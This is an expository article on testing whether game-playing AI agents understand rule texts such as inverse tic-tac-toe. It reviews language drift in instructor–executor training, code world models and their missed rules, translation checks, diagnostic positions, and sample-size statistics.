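The outcome of training depends on the starting values of p and q. The slope of the reward is 2q − 1 with respect to p, and 2p − 1 with respect to q. If training follows these slopes, p + q − 1 changes at a rate of 2(p + q − 1), so if p + q starts below 1, it keeps falling until both probabilities are 0. For example, an executor that starts by obeying 70% of messages (q = 0.7) will end up doing the opposite of what it is told if its instructor starts at p = 0.2.

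The remedy is to train the same executor on a second game in which the correct buttons are swapped, with a separate instructor for each game. If the instructors start with the same probability p, their effects on the executor cancel at first. An executor that starts with q above ½ then pushes p towards 1 in the original game and towards 0 in the swapped one. From then on, playing with either instructor rewards the executor for taking the words literally. Jacob and colleagues prove that this removes the drift, though only for such simple agents.

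They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies of archers, cavalry, dragons and other units. The instructor and executor networks first learned from human commands and moves, then trained together to win. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human commands, so its instructions were always in normal English. Even so, the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one named in the command. The researchers suggest that training particularly favored a change in the meaning of "swordman" because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so an executor that built spearmen instead tended to do better.

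Training one executor on three versions of the game, each with different unit strengths, reduced the problem. For each unit name, one can measure the share of cases in which the executor built something else. Added up over all the names, these shares come to 2.98 after ordinary training and 1.98 after training on three versions. The total would be 0 if the executor always built the unit named.

The win rates that Jacob and colleagues give as further evidence are less convincing. With their own instructors, the executor trained on three versions won 76.5% of games and the ordinary one won 65.7%. With an instructor that had only imitated humans, they won 60.7% and 48.4%. Changing the instructor lowered their win rates by similar amounts, about 16 and 17 points, so most of the difference between the two executors reflects better play in general.

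### How far to trust written reasoning

A language model that reasons before it moves also produces readable text, which often restates the rules and can affect the move. In Cheng and colleagues' language experiments, Gemma played tic-tac-toe from German rules much better when it reasoned in English. Arghal and colleagues found a related effect inside GPT-OSS-20B, where their probe predicted the model's first move correctly in 41.5% of cases just before reasoning began and 66.5% just after it ended. The model seems to make much of its decision while it writes.

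Their results also show that the goal is easier to detect before the agent reasons, while the next move is easier to detect afterwards. After reasoning, the probes labelled about 60% of the squares on the map correctly, down from 75% before, and were less accurate at locating the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the surroundings to selecting the next action.

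None of this shows whether the written reasons determined the move. Qwen3-4B, for example, named the right strategy for Nim as readily in French as in English but followed it far less often in French. The two-button game also suggests a risk that if reinforcement learning rewards only the final move, the words in a model's reasoning could lose their usual meaning. Language models already use words in their ordinary senses when this training starts, which should slow any drift, but the networks in MiniRTS had also started from human language.

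A model's restatement of a rule is most informative about its goal when the restatement is wrong. If the rule is that three in a row loses, a model that writes "three in a row wins" and then completes a line has almost certainly misread the text. But a model that restates the rule correctly may still complete a line.

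## Does translating the rules into code prevent misreading?

The goal of a tree-search program is written in a few readable lines of code, but somebody has to write them for every new game. A language model can do this from the rule text, producing a *code world model*, a program that simulates the game for a planner. The language model reads the rules once, before play begins, and the planner then chooses every move. If the language model has misread the win condition, the mistake is in the program, where people can look for it and tests can catch it.

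### From rulebook to program

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the translator. The agent prepares for a new game in four steps.

1. The agent plays five games at random and records every position, legal move and reward.
2. Gemini receives the rule text and these records. It writes Python functions that return the legal moves, the position after a move, the player whose turn it is (or a signal that the game is over) and each player's reward.
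3. Each recorded move becomes a test of whether the functions reproduce what happened. The share of tests that the program passes is its *transition accuracy*.
4. If a test fails, Gemini gets the code back with the error message and writes a new version. The system keeps all the versions and tends to pick for revision those that pass many tests or have had few revisions so far. It stops when a version passes everything, or after 500 attempts.

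Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each. Card games also need a function that guesses hidden cards that fit what the player has seen, so that the search has complete positions to work from.

### The win condition as a line of code

Lehrach and colleagues publish the tic-tac-toe program that Gemini wrote. Here is a shortened version of the part that ends and scores the game. The function `line_owner` returns the mark that fills a line, or `None` if no mark does.

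```python
def is_over(board):
    return line_owner(board) is not None or None not in board

def rewards(board):                      # usual rule
    if line_owner(board) == 'x': return [1, -1]
    if line_owner(board) == 'o': return [-1, 1]
    return [0, 0]
```

The inverse rule, which was not part of their study, needs only this change:

```python
def rewards(board):                      # inverse rule
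    if line_owner(board) == 'x': return [-1, 1]
    if line_owner(board) == 'o': return [1, -1]
    return [0, 0]
```

The function `is_over` stays the same, because three in a row ends the game whether it wins or loses. If three in a row loses under the rule text but the program contains the first version of `rewards`, the translator has misread the win condition, and anyone who knows a little Python can see the mistake.

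The tests would almost certainly catch this mistake too. About 87% of random tic-tac-toe games end with a line, and a program that rewards the wrong player fails on every one of them. The tests would miss the mistake only if all five recorded games were draws, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 (0.127⁵).

This safeguard depends on the records, which contain the true rewards, so the agent learns its goal from the rewards as well as from the text, like the agents trained by trial and error. None of the ten games in the study reverses a familiar win condition, so the results don't show whether Gemini could translate a reversed one from the text alone.

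### Accuracy and playing strength

Five of the ten games hide some information from the players. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten so that Gemini could not have seen them before. They checked the finished programs against 10,000 further moves from games between random players and tree-search players. The agent then played 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves from the same rules and records. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, a loss or a draw.

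| Game | Transition accuracy | Wins / draws / losses | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 / 195 / 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| Four in a row on a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 182 / 1 / 17 | 0 |
| Generalized chess (5 × 5) | 100% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 / 0 / 0 | 200 |
| Quadranto (hidden positions) | 100% | 166 / 8 / 26 | 16 |
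| Hand of War (cards) | 98.1% | 68 / 14 / 118 | 16 |

A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one, and the players did not get a list of legal moves. The backgammon result therefore shows only that Gemini could not produce legal moves in the required format. The games on the 6 × 6 grid and in Connect Four are better evidence that its opponent played better, since Gemini rarely or never forfeited there. Gemini probably lost those games because it planned less well than a program that simulates 1,000 continuations, not because it misread the win condition.

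The clearest failure was gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 attempts, the program still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong. The agent beat Gemini anyway, because Gemini forfeited 199 of their 200 games. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against a planner with the true rules. The average scores match the forfeit rates exactly if each forfeit lost the player 123 points, so all the gin rummy points in this comparison seem to have come from forfeits.

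Accurate code did not guarantee good play. In Hand of War, the agent lost 119 games and won 66 against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. In backgammon, it won only 15 of 200 games against the same kind of planner running on the true rules, although its program was wrong on fewer than one test move in a thousand. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information, but their backgammon figures contradict this. They don't report what went wrong. The rare errors may have mattered a lot, or the agent may have forfeited many of these games.

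### A tiebreak that the tests missed

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) set out to show that a program can pass its tests and still lack a rule that matters. The experiment uses the generalized chess game from Lehrach and colleagues' study, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Originally, the game was a draw if both generals were still alive after 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces.

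The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose a general long before the move limit. Careful players protect their generals, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín estimates that the tiebreak decides about half of the games between tree-search players. That seems too high, because only 43% and 27.5% of such games reached the move limit in two separate measurements.

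GPT-5.4 mini then translated the rules 20 times with the tiebreak and 20 times without it. A program passed if it reproduced every move in a sample of about 40 random games. The programs that passed played against a planner with the true rules, as did a hand-written program that lacked only the tiebreak. In the table, a draw counts as half a win.

| Program used by the planner | Programs that passed | Win rate |
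|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 49.5% |
| Hand-written, without the tiebreak | – | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, complete rule text | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, rule text without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |

The hand-written program isolates the effect of the missing tiebreak rule, which is 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). The generated programs did even worse, probably because they had other small faults. Yet a program without the tiebreak was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. Its few errors barely change an average over all positions, but they occur in the positions where the game is decided.

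All nine programs that passed without the tiebreak had samples in which it never decided a game. When it did appear in the sample, no program without it passed. The tests therefore worked whenever they had a chance to. If a rule decides a share f of random games, the probability that N random games all miss it is

(1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 0.0253, the probability that the rule never appears in the sample is 36% for 40 games and 0.6% for 200. For the five games that Lehrach and colleagues recorded, it would be 88%. Multiplying this probability by the points lost when the rule is missing gives the expected loss, about 3.3 points with 40 test games. The formula assumes that a translator will include any rule that appears in the sample, which turned out to be too optimistic.

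### More examples did not help

Aguilar Martín tried to repair the programs with 54 recorded moves in which the tiebreak had decided a game. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.4 mini added the rule, even after 12 rounds of correction. In a later test, the error messages showed the correct rewards next to the program's own. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak, though nine had fixed everything else. When the text included the rule, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt.

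Small tests of other models had the same outcome. Qwen3-Coder-30B left the rule out in all three runs, and Claude Sonnet did so in both of its runs. In one of Claude's runs, it discussed the positions that didn't match in its reasoning and concluded that a draw at the move limit agreed with the specification.

In these experiments, the translators followed the written rules even where the examples contradicted them. Gopher did the opposite when it requested the value of "6", copying its examples against a written instruction. Following the text is better for an agent that is supposed to obey an unusual win condition. The missing tiebreak is a fault in the rule text rather than a misreading by the models.

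Translators sometimes supply rules that the text omits, though. The rule text for Lehrach and colleagues' bargaining game contains only general negotiation advice, such as starting with a low offer and being patient, and no actual rules. Gemini's program still has a ten-turn limit and gives both players nothing if they reach it, and its transition accuracy was 98.3%. Gemini may have inferred these rules from the recorded games or memorized them from a public implementation of the game.

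### Testing where the planner goes

Aguilar Martín recommends completing the rule text before translation and then testing the program on positions that a competent planner reaches. The testing can reveal that a rule is missing, but the failed repairs show that it doesn't supply the rule.

The invented game Beacon shows how much the choice of test games can matter. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight moves in a row that are safe for that type. Any other move loses. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed. Two random players both survive to this stage in only one game in 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand whose only error is to reverse the opponent's type at this last stage. It made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but lost all 1,200 games it played against the true rules. Replacing a single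 random test game with one played by a competent planner exposed the error.

That planner was running on a correct program, and the test compared the faulty program with the correct one. An agent that has only a new rulebook has no correct program to compare against. It can still compare its program's predictions with what happens in real games, though it may lose some of them first.

For small games with complete rules, every program that passed the ordinary tests was also right, or very nearly so, on the positions its planner visited. Aguilar Martín checked one tic-tac-toe program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search.

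### One reading for every game

Translation doesn't remove the risk of misreading, but it means that a single reading determines how the agent plays every game. In the earlier win-rate formula, r was the chance of reading the win condition correctly, w the win rate with the right goal and v the win rate with the wrong one. Suppose that somebody now checks the program, and that the check finds and corrects a misreading with probability c. Then

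win rate = [r + (1 − r)·c]·w + (1 − r)·(1 − c)·v

In the invented example, the strong planner wins 95% of its games when it has the rules right (w = 0.95) and 2% when it has misread them (v = 0.02). If it reads the rules correctly 80% of the time (r = 0.8) and nothing checks its reading, it wins 76.4% of its games. With a check that catches nine misreadings in ten, it wins 93.1%. A language model that chooses its own moves is harder to check this way, because it reads the rules again for each move.

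If the check misses an error, the planner makes the same mistake in every game, and more search makes matters worse, as with any wrong goal. Aguilar Martín compares this with *model exploitation* in reinforcement learning, where a planner favors situations its model wrongly predicts to be good. The missing tiebreak probably did harm less directly, because a planner that predicts a draw at the move limit has no reason to avoid being a piece behind.

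Reading the code also catches some errors more reliably than others. A reversed reward is easy to spot in a short function, but to notice a missing tiebreak, the reader has to compare the program with the rulebook sentence by sentence, and even that fails if the rulebook doesn't mention the tiebreak.

### Small models as translators

Lehrach and colleagues used a large model and up to hundreds of attempts per game. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to get usable programs from a single attempt by Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 23 games, first by having it reproduce correct programs and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for passing automatic tests. The trained model wrote 25 programs for each of seven other games.

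Each game has about five tests of whether a program follows the rules. Each test is a short scenario, such as a winning position or an illegal move that the program should reject. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed.

| Model | Code structure | Random play | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 77.5 | 70.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after both kinds of training | 86.3 | 75.1 | 14.4 |
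| GPT-4o | 98.4 | 84.6 | 33.8 |

Even after training, Qwen's programs failed 85.6% of the rule tests, and GPT-4o's failed 66.2%. About nine tenths of Qwen's improvement came from two games, generalized chess and a connection game called Y. Qwen passed 34.4% of the tests in Y, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4o. Neither model passed any of the tests in gin rummy.

Many of these failures may not be misreadings. A program can crash, or store the board in a way that breaks a later function, even if the model understood the rule. A version of Qwen trained only by reinforcement learning wrote some programs for Quadranto that never marked the game as finished. Some of the test scenarios may also be wrong, because another language model wrote them. Serapio and colleagues did not have a planner use the programs to play, so the effect on win rates is unknown. For now, a model of this size is a poor choice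 for translating a rulebook without further checks.

### Other names, other wordings

*Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with disguised rules. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o programmed 12 board games from rule texts with invented names. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with the marks A and V. The models got no error messages and no second attempt. Of the 108 programs, 42 had no errors and 26 were unplayable. Claude did best, with 20 of its 36 programs free of errors, including every version of tic-tac-toe and Reversi.

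In 29 of the 108 programs, the game ended wrongly or the wrong player won. Misreading the win condition would produce such errors, but some of them seem to have another cause. The rule texts were the same throughout, yet 7 of 36 programs had such an error when the models had only the rules to follow, compared with 14 of 36 when the programs also had to fit a software framework. Becker and colleagues found the errors by playing the games by hand, usually for only one or a few rounds, so they may have missed faults that show up only in rare positions.

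The experiment was not repeated with the original names, so the effect of the disguise is unknown. None of these studies gave a translator the same game in two wordings or two languages. Wording may still matter, since in the experiments with GDL, GPT-OSS 120B lost most of its correct answers when only the names were changed.

Unusual win conditions are also largely untested. In *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações*, Becker, Rossato and Tavares (2025) propose having the same three models program well-known games with one rule changed. In one version of tic-tac-toe, diagonals no longer count, but filling a 2 × 2 square wins. The prompt gives only the game's name and the change, so a model must recall the usual rules and override one of them. The proposal does not yet include results.

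## How can one test whether an agent has understood a rule text?

In most experiments with rule texts, an agent that loses may have misread the rules or planned badly. A tester can tell the two apart in a game where a program can compute the best moves, by choosing positions in which each failure leads to a different move. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for anyone with a laptop to try this:

1. Write a program that finds the best moves in every position, under the usual rule and under the inverse rule.
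2. Write several rule texts for each rule, in pairs that differ only in the win condition.
3. Check that each text describes the game the program plays.
4. Question the agent about the rules, separately from its games.
5. Let it choose moves in positions where the two rules call for different ones, and then play some full games.
6. Compare its choices across rules and across wordings, using enough positions to rule out chance.

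Comparing an agent's play under the two texts in a pair tests whether it responds to a rule change, and comparing its play across pairs tests whether it stays stable when the same rules are described differently.

### Positions that give a misreading away

In this position, it is X's turn.

```
X  X  .
X  O  .
O  O  .
```

Under the usual rule, X wins by taking the top right corner and loses after either other move. Under the inverse rule, X loses at once by taking the top right corner. X wins by taking the middle right cell, because O must then complete either a diagonal or the bottom row. X loses by taking the bottom right corner, because O replies in the middle right cell and leaves X only the top right corner.

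A single move by an agent playing under the inverse rule can therefore indicate one of three things. The middle right cell is correct, the top right corner is what a good player would choose after misreading the win condition, and the bottom right corner is a mistake under either rule, so it points to weak planning. To find more positions like this, the program lists the best moves for each position o, B(o) under the usual rule and B′(o) under the inverse rule. It keeps the positions where the two lists share no moves and at least one legal move is on neither list.

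The earlier position with two X's in the top row is less useful because X loses there under the inverse rule whatever it does, so an agent that sees this has no strong reason to prefer one move to another. Most Nim positions are no use either, but late ones such as the earlier example with piles of 5, 1 and 1 would work.

*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) uses a similar idea in a game where five stones in a line win. When an agent can complete a line on its next move, the rules alone determine the correct move, so a tester can identify a failure to play it as the agent's error without a comparison group. A tester could reuse these positions with the rule inverted, so that five in a line loses. Completing the line would then suggest that the agent had not understood the new rule.

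Suppose two agents each face 100 positions like the one above under the inverse rule (the numbers are invented).

| Agent | Correct move | Best move under the usual rule | Wrong under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| Second | 66 | 17 | 17 |

Both score 66%, but they seem to fail for different reasons. Let r be the chance that an agent reads the rule correctly and s the chance that it finds the best move for the goal it has formed. If its slips are spread evenly over the two other moves, then

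share wrong under both rules = (1 − s)/2

share correct − share best under the usual rule = (2r − 1)(3s − 1)/2

For the first agent, this gives s = 0.8 and r = 0.8, so the agent misreads the rule a fifth of the time. For the second, it gives s = 0.66 and r = 1, so the agent always reads the rule correctly but plays worse than the first.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about slips. An agent that understands the inverse rule but looks only one move ahead would never take the top right corner, and would choose blindly between the other two cells. The formulas would then give r = 0, the opposite of the truth. It is safer to report the three counts and treat r as a rough guide. Testing the agent on the same positions with the usual rule text provides a further check, because an agent that plays them well can evidently plan well enough, at least for the usual goal.

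### Writing the texts

If "loses" always signals the inverse rule, an agent could pass by reacting to that word alone, so some pairs should use "loses" to describe the usual rule. For example, "If a player gets three in a row, the other player loses" describes the usual rule, and changing "loses" to "wins" makes it describe the inverse rule. Other pairs can use synonyms, a new story, the number game or another language.

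Including a rule change that isn't a reversal also helps. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses 121 games about making lines, many of which would work for this. In some, diagonal lines don't count, or only diagonal lines count. In another, one player needs three in a row and the other needs only two. An agent that has only learned to do the opposite when the text sounds unusual would fail these games.

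Finally, the agent should play from a text that omits the win condition, to show what it assumes by default. *Witness* (2026), which tests models on puzzle games with hidden rules, includes a control of this kind. One prompt stated the rules and the other gave general advice of the same length, so extra text alone could not explain a difference in scores. With the rules, the model Opus-5 scored 34.1 points higher and solved every level in the test. A second model still had considerable trouble even with the rules, so discovering them was not its only problem.

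### Checking that a text describes the game

If a rule text is wrong or incomplete, an agent can follow it perfectly and still appear to misread the rules. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check for such faults, used on 50 computer-generated card games with betting. A language model rebuilt each game as a program from its rulebook alone, and the researchers compared this program with the engine, the program that runs the game. Any difference means that the rulebook, the engine or the rebuilt program has a fault.

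To test the check, the researchers planted changes in the engines of ten games. Four kinds of change affected play: removing a legal action, charging a cost one step late, delaying the update of the opponent's visible chip count, and discarding the newest card instead of the oldest. The check flagged 66 of these 68 harmful cases. The two it missed were among the eight with the wrong discard. It flagged none of the harmless cases, in which they had only reworded the text or split a simultaneous step in two.

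The check gave less clear results on the real games. Most of its 82 flags came from errors in the rebuilt programs, but two revealed faults in the wording that the researchers had not known about, one of them an undefined "top card". A flag is therefore a reason for a person to look at the text, since discarding every flagged text would mostly remove good ones.

Running the rules still caught errors that reading them had missed. The researchers and eight language-model auditors had compared all 50 rulebooks with the engine and found no fault in the engine, but the later checks found a bug that affected about 1% of matches. In 34 of the 50 games, the rulebook omitted or misstated some detail, usually a minor one. When the researchers corrected a sentence about hidden costs that was wrong in 12 games, no model changed its decisions.

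The check has a weakness with reversed win conditions, which none of the planted changes included. The model that rebuilds the game may make the same assumptions as the agent under test. Given only "The game ends when a player has three in a row", it would probably assume that this player wins. Its program would then match the engine for ordinary tic-tac-toe, and nobody would notice that the text leaves out who wins. Running the check on both texts of a pair helps, because the same assumption produces a mismatch with the engine for the inverse game. One can also ask the model to list every rule it had to guess.

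For tic-tac-toe, the comparison can cover every reachable position. For a larger game, it should include positions from games between strong players, because random games can miss an important rule, as they did with the tiebreak in generalized chess.

### Checking a translation

In *back-translation*, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back into the first language, and the tester compares the result with the original. This lets people check a text in a language they can't read. It can catch large errors such as an inverted objective, but a translator who knows the game may correct a mistake without noticing it. A language model is especially likely to do this with a famous game.

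A literal translation can also be wrong even when translating it back gives the original wording. For example, the French phrase "trois dans une rangée" translates back to "three in a row", but "rangée" suggests a horizontal row, so a French reader might think that columns and diagonals don't count. "Trois symboles alignés" would be clearer. Conversely, a good translation may come back in different words and be mistaken for a bad one.

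A native speaker is more likely to notice the problem with "rangée". But reviewers who have the English text beside them, or who already know the game, tend to read the meaning they expect into the translation. One reviewer may also accept a phrase that another finds ambiguous. A better method is to give native speakers only the translation, then have them say who won on finished boards and choose moves in a few diagnostic positions. If several make the same unexpected choice, the translation probably needs revising. Their answers also provide a human score to compare with the agent's.

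### What to ask the agent

An agent can answer a question about a rule by copying a sentence from the text, so the questions need to test more than recall. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about a game in which companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company moves 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by taking risks. The company in front at the end gets a prize, but the more often it took risks, the more likely it is to lose everything. The researchers asked 41 questions, or *probes*, in several versions and collected 685 answers.

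| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final scores | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A tester who asked only recall questions would have concluded that Qwen knew the game. Its lower scores on other tasks don't prove that it misread the rules, because several of those tasks need arithmetic. When the prompt included a verified calculation, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%. Qwen also followed the required answer format only 32.1% of the time, so a strict grading program would have marked many correct answers wrong.

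Pham and colleagues also asked each question in two wordings. The two answers differed in 12 of the 41 pairs, but in only three of those was one marked correct and the other wrong. If a question has one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so the model was presumably wrong both times in most of the other nine pairs. Checking only correctness would have missed most of these differences, and a tester who counted only changed answers might have overestimated how much the wording affected the score.

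For tic-tac-toe, three questions cover the main steps. First, the agent is asked what happens to a player who gets three in a row, which tests recall. Next, it is shown a finished board and asked who won, as in the fixed-board questions in VLM-Fix. Finally, it is shown the diagnostic position and asked what the result would be if X took the top right corner. To answer this, the agent has to apply the rule to a move, but it doesn't have to plan.

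Questions about a rule can change how an agent plays by reminding it of the rule. The tester should therefore ask them in a copy of the conversation and let the original continue without them.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on computer and robot tasks with unusual rules, such as writing a message in a particular letter case or stacking objects in a particular order. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, so an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one version. When the paper compared what the models knew about the rules with how they acted, the models had learned the rules from video demonstrations.

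GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. On robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the runs. Much of this gap may be unrelated to the rules, because a long computer task or a delicate arm movement can fail in many ways. A board game makes the comparison easier, since the agent acts by naming a cell and its results with the usual rule text provide a baseline for how well it plays when the rule isn't strange.

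GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the computer tasks under the three rule versions, and 37.8% under all three. Liu and colleagues point out that 37.8% is only half of its best single rate. But the joint rate could not have exceeded 48.6%, the lowest single rate, so when the agent solved a task under either of the harder versions, it usually solved it under the other two as well. It is still worthwhile to score a position as passed only if the agent plays correctly under both texts of a pair. An agent that ignores the text and always follows the usual rule would score 100% with that rule, 0% with the inverse one and 0% on the joint measure, but its average would be an unremarkable 50%.

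The direction of an agent's mistakes can also suggest what it is trying to do. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models arcade games drawn with text characters, with the rules in English. Agents often failed by walking repeatedly into a wall that separated them from a key. They seemed to have identified the key as something they needed but not a way around the wall. Agents walked into walls an average of 137 times in a row in games they lost and 14 times in games they won.

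The researchers did not ask the agents about the rules, so they could only infer what the agents knew from where the agents moved. The figure of 137 may exaggerate how badly the agents reasoned. In the standard setting, a model saw only the current screen and not its earlier moves, so after choosing the wrong direction once, it had little reason to choose differently the next time. Lost games may also last longer, which leaves more time for walking into walls.

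Another failure in these games came from grounding. Picking up a key changes the label of the player's character from "nokey" to "withkey". Some models then acted as if the character had disappeared, although the prompt explained the new label and o3-mini handled it correctly. A quiz about the win condition would not have revealed this problem.

Legal play is also weak evidence of understanding. Jain and Kumar found that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the rules of Ludo in fewer than 1% of their choices but followed opposite strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the same moves are legal under the usual and the inverse rule, so legal play doesn't show which rule the agent has understood.

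### How many positions and games?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two average scores. In its simplest form it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one question. If the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For two separate sets of games with a win rate near p and no draws, V is 2p(1 − p), so each condition needs about

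n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

games. To detect a difference of ten points near 50%, that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 games with each text. A difference of five points takes 1,600 games, while 100 games are enough for one of 20 points. Near a win rate of 90%, ten points take about 144 games.

Testing both texts on identical positions is cheaper, because a hard position tends to be hard with either text. Take an invented test with 200 positions, in which an agent chooses correctly in 170 with one text and in 156 with the other. It is right with both in 150 positions, only with the first text in 20, and only with the second in 6. The difference is 14 positions, or seven points. A *paired test* uses only the positions where the results differ, and its standard error is

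√(20 + 6 − 14²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.025

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the tester ignored the pairing, the interval would run from about −1 to 15 and the result would be inconclusive. An unpaired test would need about 480 positions per text to be as precise as the paired one.

Full games are harder to pair because the positions differ as soon as the agent makes a different move, but one can still balance them. Shadarevian and colleagues had two models play the same deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither benefited from better cards.

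Repeated measurements can make a test look bigger than it is. Eight rotated and reflected copies of one tic-tac-toe position are not independent, and neither are paraphrases of one question. Miller treats all translations of a question as a single cluster. In a mathematics test of 250 questions in several languages, 2,500 items in total, this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeatedly samples whole questions at random, keeping all paraphrases of each question together. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers paired and clustered comparisons.

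The rule texts used in a test are a sample, just as the games are. Ten thousand games with one paraphrase can show very precisely how much worse an agent plays with it, but they provide almost no evidence about paraphrases in general. To generalize, the tester needs to use more texts.

Some differences between texts also arise because models don't always answer the same way twice. In the GENSTRAT experiments, models repeated their answer to an identical prompt 88% to 97% of the time. With corrected rulebooks, their decisions matched the original ones 84% to 94% of the time, so some of the mismatches would probably have occurred without the corrections. A test of rewording should therefore include a run in which the text stays the same.

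To claim that an agent is stable, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say five points, and then require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that range. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small test will rarely find one. With 400 separate games per text and a win rate near 50%, the interval extends seven points in each direction, so even identical scores would not establish stability. The test would need at least about 770 games per text.

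### Familiar games and new ones

A model may play tic-tac-toe well from memory rather than by reading the rules. *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri, proposes a test that avoids this problem. An agent would receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in plain language only when play begins, and would have to follow them without human help. Chaudhri calls it the Gardner test, after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine and discussed reverse tic-tac-toe almost 70 years ago.

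Withholding the rules until the start keeps developers from preparing an agent for a particular game. But a language model may already have read about the game, since the proposal draws on Gardner's published games as well as Connect Four, Hex and Pentago. Under the proposal, an agent would also fail if it did not follow a rule exactly, but no finite test can show that an agent will always follow the rules. After 300 games without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

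In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, OpenAI's o1, invent the games instead. It wrote 1,000 rulebooks and a program for each game, and the researchers trained agents on the games by self-play. They discarded games that crashed or never ended, and kept only those where one trained agent could beat another more than 80% of the time. This left 126 games. In each, the weaker agent of such a pair became the opponent.

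Each model played every game 30 times, with the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves in the prompt. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. These models are now old. Their low scores do not show that they misread the rules. In one match that the researchers describe, o1 lost because it traded pieces badly and left its own side undefended. Thirty matches are also too few to compare two models on a single game, because only a difference of about 37 percentage points would be reliably detectable.

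Verma and colleagues checked the rulebook against the program by hand for ten of the 126 games, and all ten matched. That is encouraging, but even if one game in five had a fault, there would be an 11% chance of finding none in a sample of ten. A check like the one in GENSTRAT could cover the other 116 games.

An invented game may also be an old one with a new description. When the researchers had GPT-4o generate games, only ten passed the filters, and eight of those were close variants of tic-tac-toe. The games from o1 were more varied, but one of them, Isolation, is mathematically the same as Dawson's Chess, a puzzle from the 1930s that has its own literature. In Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and whoever leaves the opponent without a move wins.

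The generated card games in GENSTRAT are a harder reading test for newer models because each rulebook combines many small rules. In one game, every king lowers the value of a hand. Shadarevian and colleagues computed the best play for 27 of the games and scored the models' decisions in 24 of them. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move in 99.1% of its decisions. It is very unlikely to have done this if it had often misread the rulebooks, so its play is enough to show that it usually understood them, without a separate quiz.

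However, a thorough test of inverse rules needs familiar games as well as new ones. New games rule out memory, but they give the model no old habit to overcome. A model may follow "the last player to move loses" in a game it has never seen and still complete a line in inverse tic-tac-toe, where that loses the game. Isolation could serve as a partly familiar case. On 13 squares, a program can quickly compute the best moves whether the last player to move wins or loses.
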